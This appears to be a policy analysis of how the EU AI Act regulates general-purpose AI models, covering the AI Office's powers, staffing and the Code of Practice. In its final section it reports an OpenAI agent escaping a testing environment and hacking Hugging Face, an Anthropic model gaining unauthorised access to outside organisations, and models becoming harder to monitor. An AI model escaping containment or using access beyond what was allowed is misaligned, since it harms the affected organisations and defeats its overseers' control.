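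The limit at systemic risk makes sense because releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A provider can evaluate a model and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards by reporting an incident. The Act gives researchers less access than Reddel wanted. Bommasani and colleagues found no provision giving independent researchers access to models, although the EU's Digital Services Act has one for online platforms.

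### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The negotiators kept binding duties in the agreement of 8 December. The codes that the three governments had wanted in place of legal duties became one way for providers to show compliance. The maximum fine for providers rose above what Parliament had proposed, to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The governments got more of what they wanted on the duties for ordinary models. Bommasani and colleagues found that the duty to comply with copyright law is the only requirement for these models that goes beyond disclosing information. The other requirements are for documentation and resemble a detailed model card, except that providers can be fined for not complying. Parliament had wanted every provider to test its models and reduce their risks, but those duties now apply only to models with systemic risk.

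The later study *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* divides the rules as a whole into 31 requirements for foundation model developers and classes 27 of them (87%) as disclosures. The total depends on how one divides the text (Bommasani and colleagues had counted 25). A simple count also gives a line of documentation the same weight as months of safety testing. In TFS's estimate for Article 28b, evaluations made up more than half the cost even for the smallest models it considered.

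Only one of the 31 requirements involves telling the public anything: providers must publish a summary of their training data. Parliament's draft emphasized public transparency more. Under the final rules, most information goes to public authorities or downstream developers, so an outside researcher who doubts a provider's safety tests has no general right to see the results.

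## Enforcement through the AI Office and the Code of Practice

Most of the information that providers must disclose goes to public authorities, so the rules depend on whether those authorities can check it and act on it. At TFS, Reddel researched this question and the planned AI Office, but her biographies mention no resulting paper.

TFS's publications do not show which ideas were Reddel's. Its 2023 blueprint included measures for effective enforcement, but TFS credits only Moës and Ryan. According to a biography in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Moës was also studying the Act's enforcement mechanisms while legislators were drafting it, so Reddel was not the only person at TFS working on the subject.

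The Future Society (TFS) welcomed the planned Office in its statement *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (30 January 2024), saying that a body inside the Commission could adapt policy as the technology advanced. It considered a panel of independent experts crucial for developing methods to evaluate the most capable models. TFS did not ask for a minimum number of staff, competitive pay or independence from the Commission. That is understandable in a statement meant to win votes for a finished text, but staff and pay soon became the main complaints about the Office.

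### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), before Parliament had voted on the Act. According to the entry *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology rather than a separate agency.

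When the Commission presented the Office on 29 May 2024, it had five units. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* lists their subjects as consistent regulation, safety and systemic risks, research and development, socially useful applications such as cancer diagnosis, and innovation policy. The Office therefore promotes the industry that it also regulates. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, questioned this combination because many of the aims conflict. (This is Max Reddel, not Felicity.)

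Because the Office is part of the Commission, it could start with existing staff, whereas an independent agency would have needed its own legislation and probably years to set up. But the Commission decides whether to fine a provider, and it also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI and hoped that American politics had become more favourable. A large fine for an American company could complicate those talks, and the Office has no separate legal status to protect it from that pressure.

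The Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models increase in steps. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. These evaluations can include access to source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

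The last step is a fine, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The limit is €15 million, or 3% of turnover for providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers, even to a first request for information.

The Scientific Panel, which TFS had praised, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on which models to classify as posing them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act*. The panel has 60 members but first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One of its two leaders is Nicolas Moës, who worked on TFS's blueprint and whom Uuk lists as vice-chair.

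The Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream developers who want to report a model's provider. The second could help a start-up that lacks the bargaining power to get documentation from a large provider. But the start-up may depend on the provider it reports, and the Office's promise of confidentiality may not help if the provider can guess who complained.

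### CFG's criticism of the Office

Reddel had joined the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) by the time it published *The EU AI Act*, an assessment of the law written after the Council approved it in May 2024. The article first appeared in Tech Policy Press. CFG's version has no byline, so its criticisms are CFG's, and there is no evidence that Reddel wrote any of them.

CFG called the Act a solid start and approved of regulating general-purpose models directly. Its main worry was enforcement. CFG thought the AI Office looked like "a rebranding of existing units" in the Commission and compared badly with the UK's AI Safety Institute. That institute, also a government body, had attracted well-known researchers by working more like a start-up. CFG wanted an office that could make decisions much faster than EU institutions usually do, and thought it might eventually become the core of an independent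 agency enforcing several digital laws.

The description was partly fair. Several of the five units continued the Commission's usual work on research and innovation, but the safety unit brought in outsiders. Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names recruits from Oxford, Google and the UK institute itself.

CFG's complaint about pay has held up better. CFG said that private companies offered up to ten times as much as the Office for technical roles, and urged the EU to pay such experts more even if this created large pay gaps among its staff. More than a year later, the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn $1 million or more. EU employees pay little tax, but this makes up for only a small part of the difference.

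Besides low pay, Transformer blames a hiring process that takes months, a requirement that staff be EU citizens, and pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. By August 2025 it had about 250 employees, around 90 of them technical, although it had no AI law to enforce. It had started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to CFG. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

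Daily Sabah reported in 2024 that the AI Office would have 140 staff. It had more than 125 in September 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. These totals are a poor measure of its capacity to supervise advanced models because they include everyone working on research funding and innovation. Axel Voss, the German MEP, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, days before the Commission gained its full powers.

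Petropoulos and Max Reddel argued in late 2024 that the Commission should hire the AI Office's lead scientific adviser from outside, because it very probably did not already employ a suitable scientist and because a respected adviser would attract other experts. The application deadline passed that December, and the post was still vacant the following September. By August 2026 the Office had appointed an outside scientist, the Oxford computer science professor Alessandro Abate, but too late for him to shape its early hiring.

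CFG also asked for a foresight unit, which would study trends in computing power, develop scenarios for future capabilities and use them to plan hiring and evaluations. None of the original five units had this task. The Office has since done some related work, and in November 2026 it presented a survey of technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, covering new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The survey is useful, but it describes what has already happened and does not replace scenarios. CFG wanted the Office to prepare for new kinds of risk before they appeared, which is especially important because the Office recruits so slowly.

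CFG's request for more central enforcement has been partly met. The Act originally left national authorities to enforce most rules for AI systems, and CFG doubted that smaller countries could find enough experts. The AI Office now enforces the transparency rules and the prohibitions for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still handle the other systems.

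CFG's most ambitious demand was mandatory outside evaluation of the most advanced models, before both development and release. Under the Act, companies test their own models and the Office steps in if they do it badly. CFG thought this would probably be good enough for models like GPT-4, but that later models might help someone create a pandemic, or that hackers might steal them and remove their safeguards. Nobody can recall a stolen model, so correcting problems afterward would be too late.

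One of CFG's arguments for outside evaluation is weak. It said companies cannot evaluate such risks themselves because there is no science of safe AI, but outside evaluators would lack that science too. The better argument is that a company has a commercial reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably, and an independent evaluator has less of one. CFG also pointed out that a company able to spend $100 million on training GPT-4 could afford an evaluation, which is hard to dispute for companies of that size. The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not specify who must do the evaluation, so the drafters of the Code of Practice had to decide.

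### How the Code of Practice works

The Act describes the duties of model providers in fairly general terms. In an article on the enforcement of EU digital laws, the Centre for Future Generations explains that after ChatGPT's release, legislators took technical specifications out of the main text and left them to technical standards and a code of practice. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes how, under Article 56, the Code sets out ways for providers to comply with Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55, which covers those with systemic risk.

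A provider can rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU adopts formal standards. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The Office invited participants in the summer of 2024, and independent experts then led four working groups. They published drafts on 14 November and 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties applied. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed.

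Those stakeholders did not all have the same access. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions a survey, working group meetings and separate workshops for providers. This partly supports Carey's concern that companies help to define the risks they create. The drafters could hardly have written workable rules without consulting providers, who know most about how the models are trained and tested, but civil society groups had reason to watch closely for concessions to them.

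WITNESS, a human rights organisation, joined other groups in criticising the third draft for retreating from outside evaluation as the default, defining systemic risk too narrowly and weakening protection of human rights. TFS also wanted changes and published five recommendations for the draft in *Closing the Gap*. Reddel had left TFS before the drafting began, and no published source connects her with the Code through CFG.

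The final Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form on which providers document their models for the authorities and downstream developers. The copyright chapter covers, among other things, how providers collect text and images from websites whose owners do not want their content used for training. Both apply to general-purpose models in general.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework explaining how they will assess risks and decide which are acceptable, and they give the Office a report on each model at release. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, through a more open-ended process. This leaves WITNESS's second complaint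 partly unanswered, because providers have more discretion over risks that are not on the list.

The final Code requires signatories to have a model tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff, with two exceptions. A provider can skip outside evaluation of a risk if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

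The second exception is realistic because there are still few qualified evaluators. But it gives providers little reason to help the field grow, and they largely decide how hard to search for an evaluator. The Code meets much of CFG's demand for evaluation before release, but only for companies that sign. It does not meet the demand for an outside check before development starts, which would let evaluators examine a company's security and safety plans before a dangerous model exists.

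Most of the leading providers signed the Code of Practice. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to it by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page that tracks the drafting. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Transformer counted 27 signatories by mid-September.

### The first months of enforcement

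The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained its full powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but it now expected providers to have checked whether their models were covered, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

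If Mätzler's reading is right, the Code has become a standard for non-signatories too. Meta can comply in a different way, but it will probably have to show that the result is about as good.

Two incidents that summer gave the Office harder cases. An OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed this in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated it as the first test of the rules.

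Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent was still being tested. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because in its guidelines it already expects providers of the most advanced models to manage risks during development. That answer would be weaker for a model that a company never intended to release in Europe.

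OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine providers, so OpenAI could argue that a fine should not apply retroactively. It could not argue this about misleading answers to the later requests.

The OpenAI incident supports CFG's view that some checks have to come before release. An evaluation just before launch would have been too late to prevent an escape during testing. An earlier review of the company's security might have found the weakness.

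In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

That month TFS, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Because the strictest duties still rely on providers' own declarations, they also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including figures for compute and evaluation results. CFG had objected to self-reporting two years earlier. Verification is the harder demand to meet because the Commission needs engineers to check a provider's reply, while a few lawyers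 are enough to send the request.

By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and had not yet opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open one before the end of the month.
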